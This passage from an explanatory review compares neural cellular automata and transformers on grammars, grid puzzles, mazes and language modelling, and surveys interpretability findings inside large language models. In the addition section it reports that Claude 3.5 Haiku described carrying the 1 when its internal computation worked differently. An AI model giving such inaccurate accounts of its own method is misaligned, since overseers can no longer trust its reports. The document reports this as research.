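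Allen-Zhu and Li's other evidence comes from attention. Tokens attend mostly to other tokens at certain distances, regardless of the string. After subtracting this effect of distance, they found that the last token of a phrase attends most strongly to the last tokens of the phrases just before it.

Dynamic programming, the method behind CKY, requires this kind of reading. The expression id + id × id consists of "id" followed by "+ id × id". If each phrase's record is stored at its last token, the final id has to read the first id to combine the two phrases. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the transformer implements something like dynamic programming. They don't claim to know which version, since the same table can be filled in exponentially many ways.

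The probe results are strong, but the evidence linking them to attention is weaker. The transformer in the "fixed attention" column averages earlier tokens over windows of several lengths and can't adapt its attention to the input. It encodes the tree as well as the others do, and its next-token probabilities are closer to the true ones than those of the published GPT-2 design. So attention to phrase endings can't be necessary for encoding the tree, although the transformers with relative positions, which can adapt their attention, predicted best. Removing attention to phrase endings from a trained model would show how much that model depends on it.

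*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) proves that a transformer can hold the entries of such a table in its neurons and combine them layer by layer. The proof constructs the weights by hand, so it does not show that training finds this method.

### Why the two results differ

Wei's transformer shows no sign of a parse tree, while Allen-Zhu and Li's transformers clearly encode one. The two studies differ in grammar, size, training target and what the researchers measured.

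The grammar is the most likely reason. Wei's training strings are mostly flat, so they hardly ever require a tree, whereas predicting the next token well in Allen-Zhu and Li's grammars requires tracking phrases at several levels. Wei's attention maps also come from the transformer that fails on ((id)), so it would be surprising if they showed parsing. The retrained version, which handles nesting, would be better to probe.

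Model size probably matters too. Allen-Zhu and Li report that transformers much smaller than GPT-2 small could not learn their hardest grammar, while about 100,000 parameters were enough to learn a simple grammar of English. Wei's largest transformer is therefore big enough to learn some real phrase structure.

The evidence on the training target is mixed. A next-token loss trains the network at every position, whereas a yes-or-no verdict gives it only one bit per string. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared training targets on the same data. One of its five tasks was turning statements into questions. The training sentences fit two rules, moving the first auxiliary or moving the main one, because the two are the same word in sentences like "My walrus does move". The test sentences distinguish the rules with examples like "My walrus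 who doesn't sing does move", where only moving the main auxiliary gives a grammatical question.

Across the five tasks, only transformers trained to predict every token followed the rule based on phrase structure consistently. Those trained to classify sentences, or to predict only the output, often did not. The table above is consistent with this, since DeBERTa, which learns by filling in hidden tokens, encodes the levels near the root less well.

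Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, found no such advantage. They trained networks of about 64,000 parameters to decide whether strings belonged to each of 18 formal languages, using strings of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on strings of up to 500. Adding a next-token loss helped in some cases and hurt in others, and training on the yes-or-no answer alone most often worked best. Both results could be right, because this study tested longer strings while Ahuja and colleagues tested unfamiliar sentence structures.

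Butoi and colleagues also compared transformers with simple recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and, like an NCA, apply the same weights at each step. The best recurrent networks scored 100% on parity and on brackets nested at most three deep, while the best transformers scored 60% and 82%. Reusing one rule seems to help with longer inputs, even without a grid. The transformers did worst on illegal strings only one or two edits away from a legal one, which is another reason to test Wei's transformer on swapped tokens.

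### Grid puzzles

Grid puzzles should suit cellular automata better than strings do. The best-known collection is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

Xu and Miikkulainen (2025), in *Neural Cellular Automata for ARC-AGI*, trained a separate NCA of about 10,000 parameters on the examples of each puzzle. Of the 400 public training puzzles, they set aside 138 in which the grid changes size and 90 whose test uses a colour missing from the examples. The NCAs solved 23 of the remaining 172, or 13%.

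One NCA trained on small examples of a spiral correctly drew one on a 100 × 100 grid. Most failures were due to overfitting. Training loss became very small on 95 puzzles, but only about a dozen of these were among the 23 solved. Many local rules can fit three examples, and nothing in gradient descent favors the one the puzzle's designer intended.

*ARC-NCA* (Guichard, Reimers and colleagues, 2025) used the public evaluation puzzles, again training a new NCA for each. On the 262 puzzles that keep their grid size, a standard NCA solved 10.7% and the best single variant, a larger one with private memory in each cell, solved 16.1%. The paper compares these figures with 10.3% for GPT-4.5, which cost about a thousand times as much per puzzle.

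That comparison is unreliable because GPT-4.5's score comes from a different, private set of puzzles, and its cost is the price charged to customers, while the NCAs' cost is only electricity. GPT-4.5 is also long out of date. Guichard and colleagues mention a version of OpenAI's o3 that reached 87.5% using a great deal of computation. The NCAs are interesting here for what a few thousand weights can learn from three examples, and they don't compete with current language models.

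*CELLARC* (Lžičař, 2025) trained several architectures on the same puzzles. Each puzzle is based on a hidden rule for a one-dimensional cellular automaton with two to six colours. The network receives five input rows with their outputs and must predict the output for a sixth. Its score is the share of cells it predicts correctly.

| Method | Parameters | Familiar difficulty | Harder rules |
|---|---|---|---|
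| Transformer, large | 9.7 million | 58.0% | 32.4% |
| Transformer, small | 110,000 | 50.8% | 29.6% |
| NCA, small | 110,000 | Below 25% | Not reported |
| Look-up table built from the five examples | None | 52.5% | 29.8% |
| Always the commonest colour | None | 50.4% | 28.2% |
| Random colours | None | 29.7% | 17.6% |

On samples of 100 puzzles from each set, GPT-5 scored 62.3% and 48.1%, while the large transformer scored 61.2% and 28.1%. GPT-5's advantage was almost entirely on the harder rules.

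The NCA was the worst at predicting cellular automata, which seems odd given that it is one. Lžičař suggests that an NCA is good at running one fixed rule, whereas this task requires inferring a new rule for every puzzle. That may be true, but the NCA scored below random guessing, which points to a failure in training. A network that had only learned to repeat the most common colour would have scored twice as high. The larger NCAs ran out of memory, so this benchmark provides little evidence about what NCAs can do.

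Mazes are a clearer test of locality. In their October 2026 puzzle experiments, Spitznagel and Keuper trained NCAs on 1,000 mazes of 30 × 30 cells and checked whether the NCAs found a shortest path through new mazes. Their adaptive NCA adds a small network that chooses which other positions each cell reads at each step, including distant ones.

| Network | Parameters | Shortest path found |
|---|---|---|
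| NCA, 3 × 3 neighbourhood | 50,000 | 0.08% |
| NCA, 5 × 5 neighbourhood | 105,000 | 10.8% |
| NCA, wider fixed spacing | 150,000 | 64.3% |
| Adaptive NCA | 256,000 | 94.2% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 74.5% |
| Tiny Recursive Model with attention | 7 million | 85.3% |

The last two are looped networks built from transformer parts, and their scores come from earlier papers. The adaptive NCA beat both with far fewer parameters, but by giving up strict locality. Its cells can read from far away, much as in attention. The strictly local version hardly ever found even a valid path.

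On Sudoku, the adaptive NCA learned to read mostly from positions in a cell's own row, column and box, although those groups weren't built into it. Similarly, Allen-Zhu and Li's transformers learned to attend to phrase endings. In both cases, the network could learn where to read, and the positions it read came to follow the structure of the task. Wei's transformer could also learn where to read, but its attention didn't come to follow nested structure, which most of its strings lacked.

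The grammar and ARC experiments also show that a network can fit its training examples without learning the intended rule. Both of Wei's networks were perfect on short strings but failed on ((id)), and most of the ARC automata that fitted their examples failed the test grid.

But none of these studies measures the internals of an NCA and a transformer in the same way on a task that needs a tree. A version of Allen-Zhu and Li's grammars with three rounds of replacement instead of six would produce strings of at most 27 tokens, short enough for Wei's grid. Researchers could train both networks on these strings with the same target, then apply the same probe to each network and to untrained copies.

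## Language models trained on cellular automata or built like them

The comparisons so far gave the same task to grids and transformers separately. Two experiments from 2026 combine them. One trained transformers on the output of cellular automata before training them on text, and the other built a language model out of repeated local updates.

### Turning grids into tokens

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, suspected that text is good training material because of its structure more than its meaning. They therefore began training with sequences that have structure but no meaning. Researchers call this phase pre-pre-training because it comes before the long phase on text, which is usually called pre-training.

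Each NCA rule in this experiment is an untrained network with roughly 600 random weights. It updates a 12 × 12 grid whose opposite edges are joined, and each cell has one of ten possible colours. Every training sequence gets its own random rule and random starting grid.

To remove rules that freeze or repeat themselves, Lee and colleagues compressed each run with gzip, a common file-compression program, and kept only runs that stayed above half their original size. Repetitive runs shrink far below that. The filter does not remove chaotic rules, because noise compresses badly.

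The grids then become tokens:

1. Cut the grid into 36 patches of 2 × 2 cells.
2. Read each patch's four colours as the digits of a number, starting with the ones digit. Colours 3, 0, 7 and 1 give token 1703, and there are 10,000 possible tokens.
3. Write out the 36 tokens row by row, with a marker at each end, and continue with the grid from the next step.

One grid takes 38 tokens, so a sequence of 1,024 tokens holds about 27 grids. The transformer learns to predict the next token. Each sequence has a different rule, so the transformer can't rely on a memorised rule and has to use the earlier grids in the sequence.

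A patch's next colours depend on the 4 × 4 block of cells around it, which overlaps nine patches of the previous grid. Away from the edges, the tokens for those patches lie 31 to 45 places back in the sequence. To apply the automaton's local rule, the transformer therefore has to find the right distant tokens.

### The reported gains

After this phase, Lee and colleagues kept the transformer's weights except for the embeddings and the output layer, then trained it on text, mathematics or code. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 14 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens. These are the results for 1.6 billion parameters, with 164 million tokens in every first phase:

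| First phase | Web text | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.66 | 8.11 | 1.92 |
| NCA grids | 13.82 | 7.70 | 1.84 |
| Matched brackets | 14.36 | 7.91 | 1.85 |
| General web text | 14.69 | 8.14 | 1.89 |
| Educational web text | 14.66 | 8.16 | 1.89 |

The NCA phase lowered perplexity on web text by 5.7%, equivalent to a 2.2% drop in loss. The paper's summary gives "up to 6%" for models of 400 million to 3 billion parameters, although the smallest model's perplexity fell by 8.6%. In the largest run, which trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 98 billion tokens of educational text, perplexity fell by 6%. That model also reached the ordinary model's final perplexity with 1.6 times fewer tokens, including the NCA tokens.

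Lee and colleagues say their most surprising result is that NCA data worked better than ordinary text as a first training phase, even when the text had 1.6 billion tokens. Against that much text, the NCA model's perplexity was still 5% lower. The main phase used about 9 billion tokens of web text, so 1.6 billion more should have helped noticeably, but it hardly did. A likely reason is that the text control's learning-rate schedule and optimiser restarted between the two phases. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (*Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, 2026) found that such a restart made their own text control worse.

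The effect on solving problems was smaller. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On the programming test HumanEval, the NCA model did not differ significantly from the ordinary one. On BigBench-Lite, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the score with four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%, but with one attempt it went from 15.4% to 15.0%. Since a single answer was no more likely to be right, the gain with four attempts probably came from the model's answers varying more between attempts.

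The best kind of rule depended on the target data. Performance on web text improved most with runs that gzip compressed to more than half their size, and performance on code with runs that compressed to 30–40%. Web text compresses to 60–70% and code to 32%, so Lee and colleagues suggest matching the automata's complexity to that of the target data. The idea is sensible, but the evidence covers only two kinds of data.

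### Which layers carry the benefit

Lee and colleagues also reset parts of the network to random values between the two phases. Resetting attention hurt performance the most. Resetting the small networks that process each position separately improved performance on web text but made little difference for code.

They then looked for induction heads. A head is one of the attention units that work side by side in a layer. When a token appears for the second time, an induction head attends to whatever followed it the first time, which helps the model continue a repeated pattern. After the NCA phase, 22 times as many heads passed the threshold for this behavior as in untrained networks. Since 1% of untrained heads passed, that is about a fifth of all heads. Training on text also produces induction heads, so a network trained for equally long on text or brackets would have been a better comparison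 than an untrained one.

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, got a different result about which layers carry the benefit. They first trained transformers on simple procedures such as sorting a list, removing duplicates or merging two lists. Keeping only the attention layers from this training worked best for code without comments, but for natural language it was better to keep only the per-position networks. The two studies used different data and model sizes, so both may be right about their own models, but it is not a general rule that attention carries the benefit.

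### What the first phase teaches

Lee and colleagues argue that NCA sequences help because they train a model to infer a hidden rule from context, which text also requires. Bracket sequences are a good test of this explanation because they all follow the same grammar. If learning to infer new rules were the main benefit, training on brackets should help much less.

Bracket data helps less than NCA data in the perplexity table, but not in a larger study. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) gave models with 3 billion parameters a short first phase of training, then trained them on 21 billion tokens of text, using four different mixtures. Averaged over ten benchmarks and the four mixtures, a first phase of NCA data added 1.2 points, bracket data added 1.3, and ordinary text added about 0.2. Most of these figures come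 from single runs, so the difference between 1.2 and 1.3 isn't meaningful.

Yamaguchi and colleagues also found that training on brackets improved the models' ability to repeat a list of nouns from earlier in the text more reliably than it improved their judgement of grammar. They conclude that the useful data are those that require the model to find a specific earlier token. A model must find the matching opening bracket to predict a closing one, and must look back 31 to 45 tokens for the predecessors of an NCA patch. This seems to me the most natural explanation of why such different data have similar effects.

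Their main evidence for it is weaker than it looks, though. Training first on removing duplicates lowered performance by 7.2 points, which they attribute to the task not requiring a model to find a specific position. Yet Jiang and colleagues found that the same task improved language modelling. Jiang's group also tested it on small transformers that had to look up one value among 30 pairs. Transferring the attention layers trained on the duplicate task raised accuracy from 11% to 89%, while transferring the whole network gave only 19%. The task apparently does train attention layers to look up values, but the rest of the network interferes. Jiang and colleagues also used a few million tokens, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues' 500 steps come to about a billion, so the Yamaguchi models may have adapted too far to the task.

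A general warm-up from training on any data probably doesn't explain the gains. When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the tokens within their sequences, the gains on small algorithmic tasks disappeared. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement, also lowered accuracy sharply.

A stronger control for NCA data could use grids in which each patch usually stays the same from one step to the next and sometimes changes at random. The model would still have to look back 38 tokens, but it would have no rule to infer. If those grids helped as much as real automata, retrieval would be enough to explain the gain.

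### A replication that removed the gain

Small gains of this kind are fragile. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) trained models on one of four bracket languages before training them on one of six European languages, using two ways of splitting text into tokens and three random seeds for each combination. Across the 48 combinations for their smallest models, the bracket training helped with every seed in 20, hurt with every seed in 6, and had results that depended on the seed in 22. English benefited most consistently, with gains for every seed in 7 of its 8 combinations.

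Stern and colleagues repeated the NCA experiment with the published code and a 400-million-parameter model, and got a gain of 5.4%. They then reduced the standard deviation of the embeddings' random initial values from 1 to 0.02. This change alone, without an NCA phase, improved the model by 9.0%. With the smaller initial values, the NCA phase no longer made any difference.

Lee and colleagues had tried to rule out such an explanation. They started one model with an attention pattern typical of trained transformers, and another with weights whose overall statistics matched those after NCA training. These models reached perplexities of 17.81 and 17.77, compared with 17.83 for an ordinary start and 16.32 with the full NCA phase. This is decent evidence that the NCA phase does more than rescale the weights, but neither control seems to have used smaller embeddings. Even if the gain comes from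 real structure in the weights, a better starting point could make that structure unnecessary.

With only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, Stern and colleagues found that NCA data still helped a model of 336 million parameters, even when compared with the best starting values. By 1 billion tokens, the advantage was gone. When they deducted the computing time for the automata from the time for text, training on NCA data never beat training on text alone, even when that meant training repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. At one typical budget, spending 5% on NCAs raised the loss from 0.979 to 0.983 bits per byte of text. In their largest test, with 881 million parameters and 50 billion tokens, the NCA phase improved neither the loss nor the benchmark average.

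The models' predictions of NCA sequences also began to get worse as soon as text training started. Mixing NCA data into the text throughout training prevented this but did not clearly improve the language model.

Yamaguchi and colleagues' larger models may still have gained something, since benchmark scores can improve when the loss doesn't. But the researchers did not vary the starting values, and they tested NCA data only on models with up to 3 billion parameters. Their runs with 7 billion parameters and with 100 billion tokens used only brackets. So far, the evidence of a benefit is strongest for small models trained on very little text.

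Even a large benefit would not have shown that transformers work like cellular automata. The transformer learns to predict a grid by reading tokens dozens of positions away, which no cell in the grid can do. The rules are also random, so the sequences contain nothing an NCA has learned.

### A language model made of local updates

*TextNCA* tests the architecture instead of the data. Each token's position is a cell, and the cells repeatedly update their states from those of nearby earlier tokens. Several parts had to change from the picture-growing design of 2020:

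| | Picture-growing grid | TextNCA |
|---|---|---|
| State of a cell | 16 numbers | 512 numbers |
| How a cell reads its neighbours | Fixed filters over the eight cells around it | Attention over the nearest 7, 31 or 127 earlier tokens |
| How the state changes | The rule adds a change, and cells skip steps at random | A trained gate sets how much of each number to replace |
| Shared weights | One rule for the whole run | Three stages, each with its own rule and four updates |
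| Knowledge of the step | None | A learned signal for each of the 12 updates |

The three stages use the three widths from narrowest to widest. After 12 updates, the light cone covers 1 + 4 × (7 + 31 + 127) = 661 tokens, more than the 512 in a training sequence. A rule that read only one token back would need 511 updates to cover the same sequence.

All the models below trained for 60,000 steps on about 4 billion tokens, and the perplexities are for Wikipedia articles.

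| Model | Parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 12 layers | 54.5 million | 44.7 |
| Transformer, 6 layers | 35.5 million | 52.8 |
| TextNCA | 30.8 million | 60.3 |
| Transformer, 6 layers, reading at most 127 tokens back | 35.5 million | 63.2 |
| Looped transformer with unrestricted attention | 21.4 million | 91.7 |
| One local rule with attention | 21.4 million | 140 |
| One local rule with convolution | 29.0 million | 172 |

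The six-layer transformer is the closest in size to TextNCA, and it performs clearly better. TextNCA also needs nearly twice as much computation per training step. With the same total computation as the transformer, TextNCA's perplexity was 70.6.

The models in the last two rows are the closest to a plain NCA, since they apply one rule 12 times, with no stages. The convolutional version has almost as many parameters as the full model, so its size can't explain its very poor performance. Even this version reads 31 tokens back at every update, and *TextNCA* reports no rule limited to immediate neighbours.

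Unlike a convolution filter, attention can choose tokens by their content. Etcheverry and colleagues found no benefit from this on their puzzles, but it probably helps here because the relevant word in a text may be two or twenty places back.

Changing one part of the full model at a time gave these results:

| Change | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 60.3 |
| Six updates per stage instead of four | 73.9 |
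| Plain addition instead of the gate | 76.6 |
| Two updates per stage | 80.3 |
| No signal for the step | 82.7 |
| One rule that cycles through the three widths | 94.4 |
| Eight updates per stage | 117.9 |
| The middle width in all three stages | 119.7 |
| Stages from wide to narrow | 131.1 |

Some of these comparisons are imperfect, because removing the gate also removed 4.7 million parameters and the run without the step signal stopped early. But the order of the stages clearly matters, since reversing it more than doubles perplexity without changing the parts or the total reach.

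The paper concludes that the narrow-to-wide order accounts for most of the benefit and that repetition adds a little. Its evidence is a six-layer transformer that uses the same order of widths without repeating any layer, which reached 64.5. But the transformer with the widest setting in every layer did slightly better, at 63.2, so the order gave an ordinary transformer no advantage. The order seems to matter only when the weights repeat. Testing an automaton with the widest setting in all three stages would show whether the narrow start helps or whether the middle width was too small.

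The step signal makes the model less like a cellular automaton than it may appear, because a rule that receives a different signal at each update is no longer quite the same rule. The model depends on this signal. Its states are also still changing substantially at the last update, and running the trained model for more steps ruins its predictions. Training with two, four or six updates per stage, chosen at random, gave a model that worked at those three counts, with a perplexity of 101 to 108. It failed at three updates per stage, so it had not learned a procedure that works for any number of steps. Picture-growing grids trained with a pool of old states handle different numbers of steps much better.

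Locality seems to reduce performance most when a task depends on an exact detail. TextNCA matched the transformers at sorting reviews and news articles into categories. On SQuAD, where a model must mark the answer to a question within a passage, it scored 26.3 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer, against 28.6 for the six-layer transformer and 33.2 for the larger one. The looped transformer with unrestricted attention scored 27.4, despite being far worse at predicting text. These are single runs, and the gap between 26.3 and 27.4 is small. TextNCA's 12 updates reach across all 512 tokens, so distance alone doesn't prevent it from finding the answer. Keeping a name or a date intact is probably harder, because each cell along the way mixes it with the text in between.

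## What has been observed inside large language models

Researchers have looked inside ordinary language models for grammar, addition, recovery from damage and sudden changes in ability, all of which the grid studies also covered. Much of the evidence comes from models that are now old or small, because researchers outside the companies that build models can examine the internals only of those with public weights.

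### Sentence structure

*Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts that in 2015 and 2016, before transformers existed, people inspected the neurons of recurrent networks one at a time and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or negation. Probes soon made this search more systematic. Kendiukhov (2025) notes in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* that researchers can use probes on any layer and at any point in training.

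In the best-known result, from 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning probed BERT, a 2018 transformer, for parse trees in which each word links to the word it depends on. They searched for one linear transformation of BERT's internal word vectors that would place words close together if few links separated them in the tree. They could rebuild about 80% of the correct links from the resulting distances.

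The 80% score is less impressive than it sounds, because linking every word to the next one already gets nearly half the links right in English. A probe on a network whose recurrent layers had random weights got about 60%. Training therefore added a good deal of structure, but much less than one would infer from the 80% alone. Wei's grid has a similar problem, since a cell that merely registers its two tokens can match most of the chart.

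A powerful probe may also work out the grammar itself, or memorise the answers. Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to check for this, also in 2019. A control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" might always be 17 and "run" always 3. The model has never encountered these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on the random labels. Suppose one probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels, and a simpler one scores 96% and 70%. The simpler probe is better, because its selectivity is 26 points instead of 7.

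A selective probe still can't show that the model uses what the probe detects. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested whether a model used a property by removing it from the model's internal numbers and measuring how much the predictions worsened. How well a probe could detect a property was a poor guide to how much the model's predictions depended on it.

Activation patching tests more directly whether a model uses the information in a component. In Kendiukhov's example, a researcher runs a model on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower and saves the numbers from one component. The researcher then runs the model on a sentence about the Colosseum and replaces that component's numbers with the saved ones. If the model's answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the component carries information that affects the answer.

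Wei compared the grid's first channel directly with the CKY chart, without training a probe that could have memorised the answers. The stronger language-model studies have better baselines than Wei's, and patching replaces one specific piece of information, whereas Wei froze or shuffled whole regions.

### Addition without a travelling carry

Wei's addition network passes a carry from each column to the next. By contrast, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in 2024, used two parallel paths to compute 36 + 59 without writing any steps.

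When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the answer by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60, which gives a sum near 92. The other path handles only the last digits and finds that 6 plus 9 ends in 5, much as a person recalls an addition table. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95.

The rough estimate of the sum determines whether the tens digit is 8 or 9, so the model doesn't have to compute the carry that the school method uses for this. The estimate is good enough as long as it is less than 5 away from the true sum.

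An intervention supports the last-digit path. The researchers found the same "6 plus 9" feature active in a citation to volume 36 of a journal, where the model had to predict the year 1995. Adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year, so the year's last digit comes from 6 plus 9. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that models learn to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but have to develop their own way of doing it internally. This is a good reason not to rely on a model's account of its method.

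Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They found that each model represents a number a mostly by nine quantities:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The cosine and sine for each T give the number's position on a circle, with one full turn every T units. Together with the straight line for a, the circles form a kind of helix. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles. On the circle for T = 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 36 lies at 216 degrees and 59 at 324 degrees. Their sum is 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180 degrees. This is the position of 5, so the answer ends in 5.

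Patching experiments tested this. When a model was run on a sum with the wrong first number, replacing all its internal numbers with those for the right one raised the score for the right answer by up to 8.34. Patching in only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21. Patching in nine numbers chosen by a general compression method, which assumes nothing about circles, raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect. This comparison serves the same purpose as a control task.

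In GPT-J, one of the three models, they also found roughly where each stage happens. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to the last position. The per-position networks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later ones turn it into an answer. This account describes a model that got only 80.5% of these sums right. The helix did worse than the compression method on three of five other tasks, including division.

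The helix and Anthropic's two paths could well be compatible, since the circle for T = 10 gives the last digit, while the line and the circle for T = 100 give the size. But the teams studied different models with different methods, and other researchers disagree with both. Nikankin and colleagues concluded in 2024 that language models add using a collection of rules of thumb, each implemented by particular neurons, rather than a single algorithm.

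Some models may use carries. *Addition in Four Movements (2025)* cites work that found attention heads routing carries. It also cites a study of models with 7 billion parameters in which some layers add the columns and others propagate the carry. If each layer moved a carry by one column, each layer would correspond to one step of an automaton, but the model's fixed number of layers would limit how far the carry could move, whereas an automaton can run for more steps.

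Longer sums add another difficulty, because language models write the leading digit first. *The Lookahead Limitation (2025)* proposes that they look only one column ahead for a carry. In both 345 + 257 = 602 and 345 + 252 = 597, the tens digits add up to 9, so whether there is a carry into the hundreds depends on the units, two columns away from the first digit. A model that looks only at the tens column therefore can't determine whether the first digit is 6 or 5.

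When two numbers are added, the digits in a column determine its outgoing carry unless they sum to 9, in which case it also depends on the incoming carry. With four numbers, the incoming carry can be anything from 0 to 3, so the outgoing carry depends on it whenever the column sum ends in 7, 8 or 9, which happens three times as often. This would explain why models of that time had more trouble adding several numbers than adding two.

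These accounts all describe answers given without written working. The current models that solved most of Mohsenvand's 300-digit sums could reason at length before answering, and they may well have written out the carries. If so, the text would serve the same function as the row of cells in Wei's network.

### What happens when a component is removed

Language models often lose little performance when researchers remove a part that seems important. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A few attention heads copy the name "Mary" to the end. Removing those heads lowered the model's preference for the right name by about 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before began copying the name instead.

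In 2024, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda examined this effect, which they call self-repair, on general text. They removed single attention heads from models of several families and sizes. Later parts of the network usually made up for some but not all of the loss, and sometimes overcorrected. The amount of repair varied a lot from one text to another.

Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms. One is normalisation, in which the model rescales its final vector to a standard length before choosing a token. Suppose the vector has length 10, with 6 units pointing towards the right answer and 8 at right angles to it. Rescaling to length 1 gives the answer a score of 6/10 = 0.6. If we remove a head that supplied 2 of the 6 units, the length falls to √(4² + 8²) ≈ 8.94 and the score to 4/8.94 ≈ 0.45. If the length had stayed at 10, the score would have fallen to 0.4, so rescaling recovers nearly a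 quarter of the loss. In real models, they found that rescaling could recover up to 30% of the loss. This recovery doesn't require any later component to respond to the damage.

The other mechanism involves a few neurons in late layers that normally counteract the head's contribution. Removing the head weakens their opposing effect. Researchers disagree about why trained models have such neurons.

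Self-repair is easy to confuse with redundancy, in which several components already do the same job and none of them changes when another is removed. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability? (2026)* describes a model that does arithmetic with three numbers. The outputs of the per-position networks in layers 29 and 31 point clearly towards the answer, yet removing either network alone has little or no effect. Hardly any trace of the answer is readable in layer 20, but setting the output of its per-position network to zero lowers accuracy from 100% to 73.7%. Another removal method lowered accuracy by 19 points instead of 26, so the size of such effects depends partly on how researchers remove a component.

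A language model compensating for a removed attention head differs from an NCA grid returning to an attractor. Researchers damage a picture-growing NCA by erasing some of its state, which leaves the rule intact, so the same rule can work on the damage for hundreds of steps. Removing an attention head deletes part of the language model's rule, and only the later layers can compensate, each of them once. The language model counts as having recovered if its output is nearly the same, and no mechanism returns its internal activations to their earlier values.

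For a fairer comparison, one could delete some of an NCA's weights and see how well it still grows its picture, or add noise to a language model's state in an early layer and measure whether later layers bring that state back towards its usual value.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

From 2022, researchers listed "emergent" abilities, such as multi-step arithmetic, that small language models seemed to lack entirely and larger ones suddenly had. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how people score the answers.

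For example, suppose a model computing a ten-digit sum gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others, and the answer counts only if all ten are right.

| Accuracy per digit | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If an answer counts only when every digit is correct, a model whose per-digit accuracy rises steadily from 50% to 80% appears to learn almost nothing. Between 80% and 99%, it seems to acquire the ability suddenly. Scoring each digit separately would show steady progress throughout.

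This explains only some of the jumps. Kendiukhov cites studies in which sharp improvements remained with smoother measures. He also reports that a model's loss on its training text predicts its abilities better than its number of parameters does. On a hard task, performance may stay at chance until that loss is low enough, whether a large model reaches that level quickly or a smaller one reaches it with more data.

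The clearest sudden change happens during the training of a single model. Catherine Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers in 2022, and every one with more than one layer abruptly became better at using earlier text after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. They measured this ability by how much lower the loss was late in a passage than near its beginning. The difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, so the probability the model gave to correct late tokens went from less than 1.2 times that of correct early ones to about 1.5 times (e^0.4 ≈ 1.5).

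Induction heads formed at the same time. An induction head needs an earlier head that attends to the previous token, which forms first. This fits Trott's observation that attention to the previous token emerged after about two billion tokens. A jump that coincides with a specific new mechanism is much more informative than one that appears in a chart of a few model sizes, such as Wei's "phase transition" between two sizes of transformer.

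### How much researchers can see

Anyone with a large language model's weights can record every number it computes, switch off any neuron and run the same text again. A common argument for studying small grids, that large models are too big to see into, is therefore wrong if taken literally.

The volume of numbers is not very large for a single text. For each token, each of GPT-J's 28 layers produces a state of 4,096 numbers and the activations of 16,384 neurons. Leaving attention aside, that makes 28 × 20,480 = 573,440 numbers per token. At that rate, GPT-J produces as many numbers over about 2,100 tokens, or three pages, as Stovold and colleagues' longest gecko run.

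The rules differ far more in size than the records do. GPT-J has 6 billion weights, about 750,000 times as many as the picture-growing rule of 2020. It also has to handle any text people might write, while the NCA grows one picture. A short explanation of GPT-J is therefore much harder to find, even when the recording fits on the same phone.

Each neuron in a language model computes a number, multiplies a fixed list of values by it, and adds the result to the model's state. For years, many researchers thought individual neurons were the wrong place to look for concepts, because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars in one image network. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that when a network has more concepts than neurons, unrelated concepts share neurons. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts.

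In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it is largely a mistake to see individual neurons as mixtures of unrelated ideas. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative values separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata argues that most neurons that look mixed have grown from one idea into related ones. For example, one neuron began with the letters "iy", then came to cover "diy", and later "do it yourself".

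In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Part of the change comes from better tools and newer models, and part from a different idea of what counts as one job. Cammarata says the figure depends on the threshold for weak responses and presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

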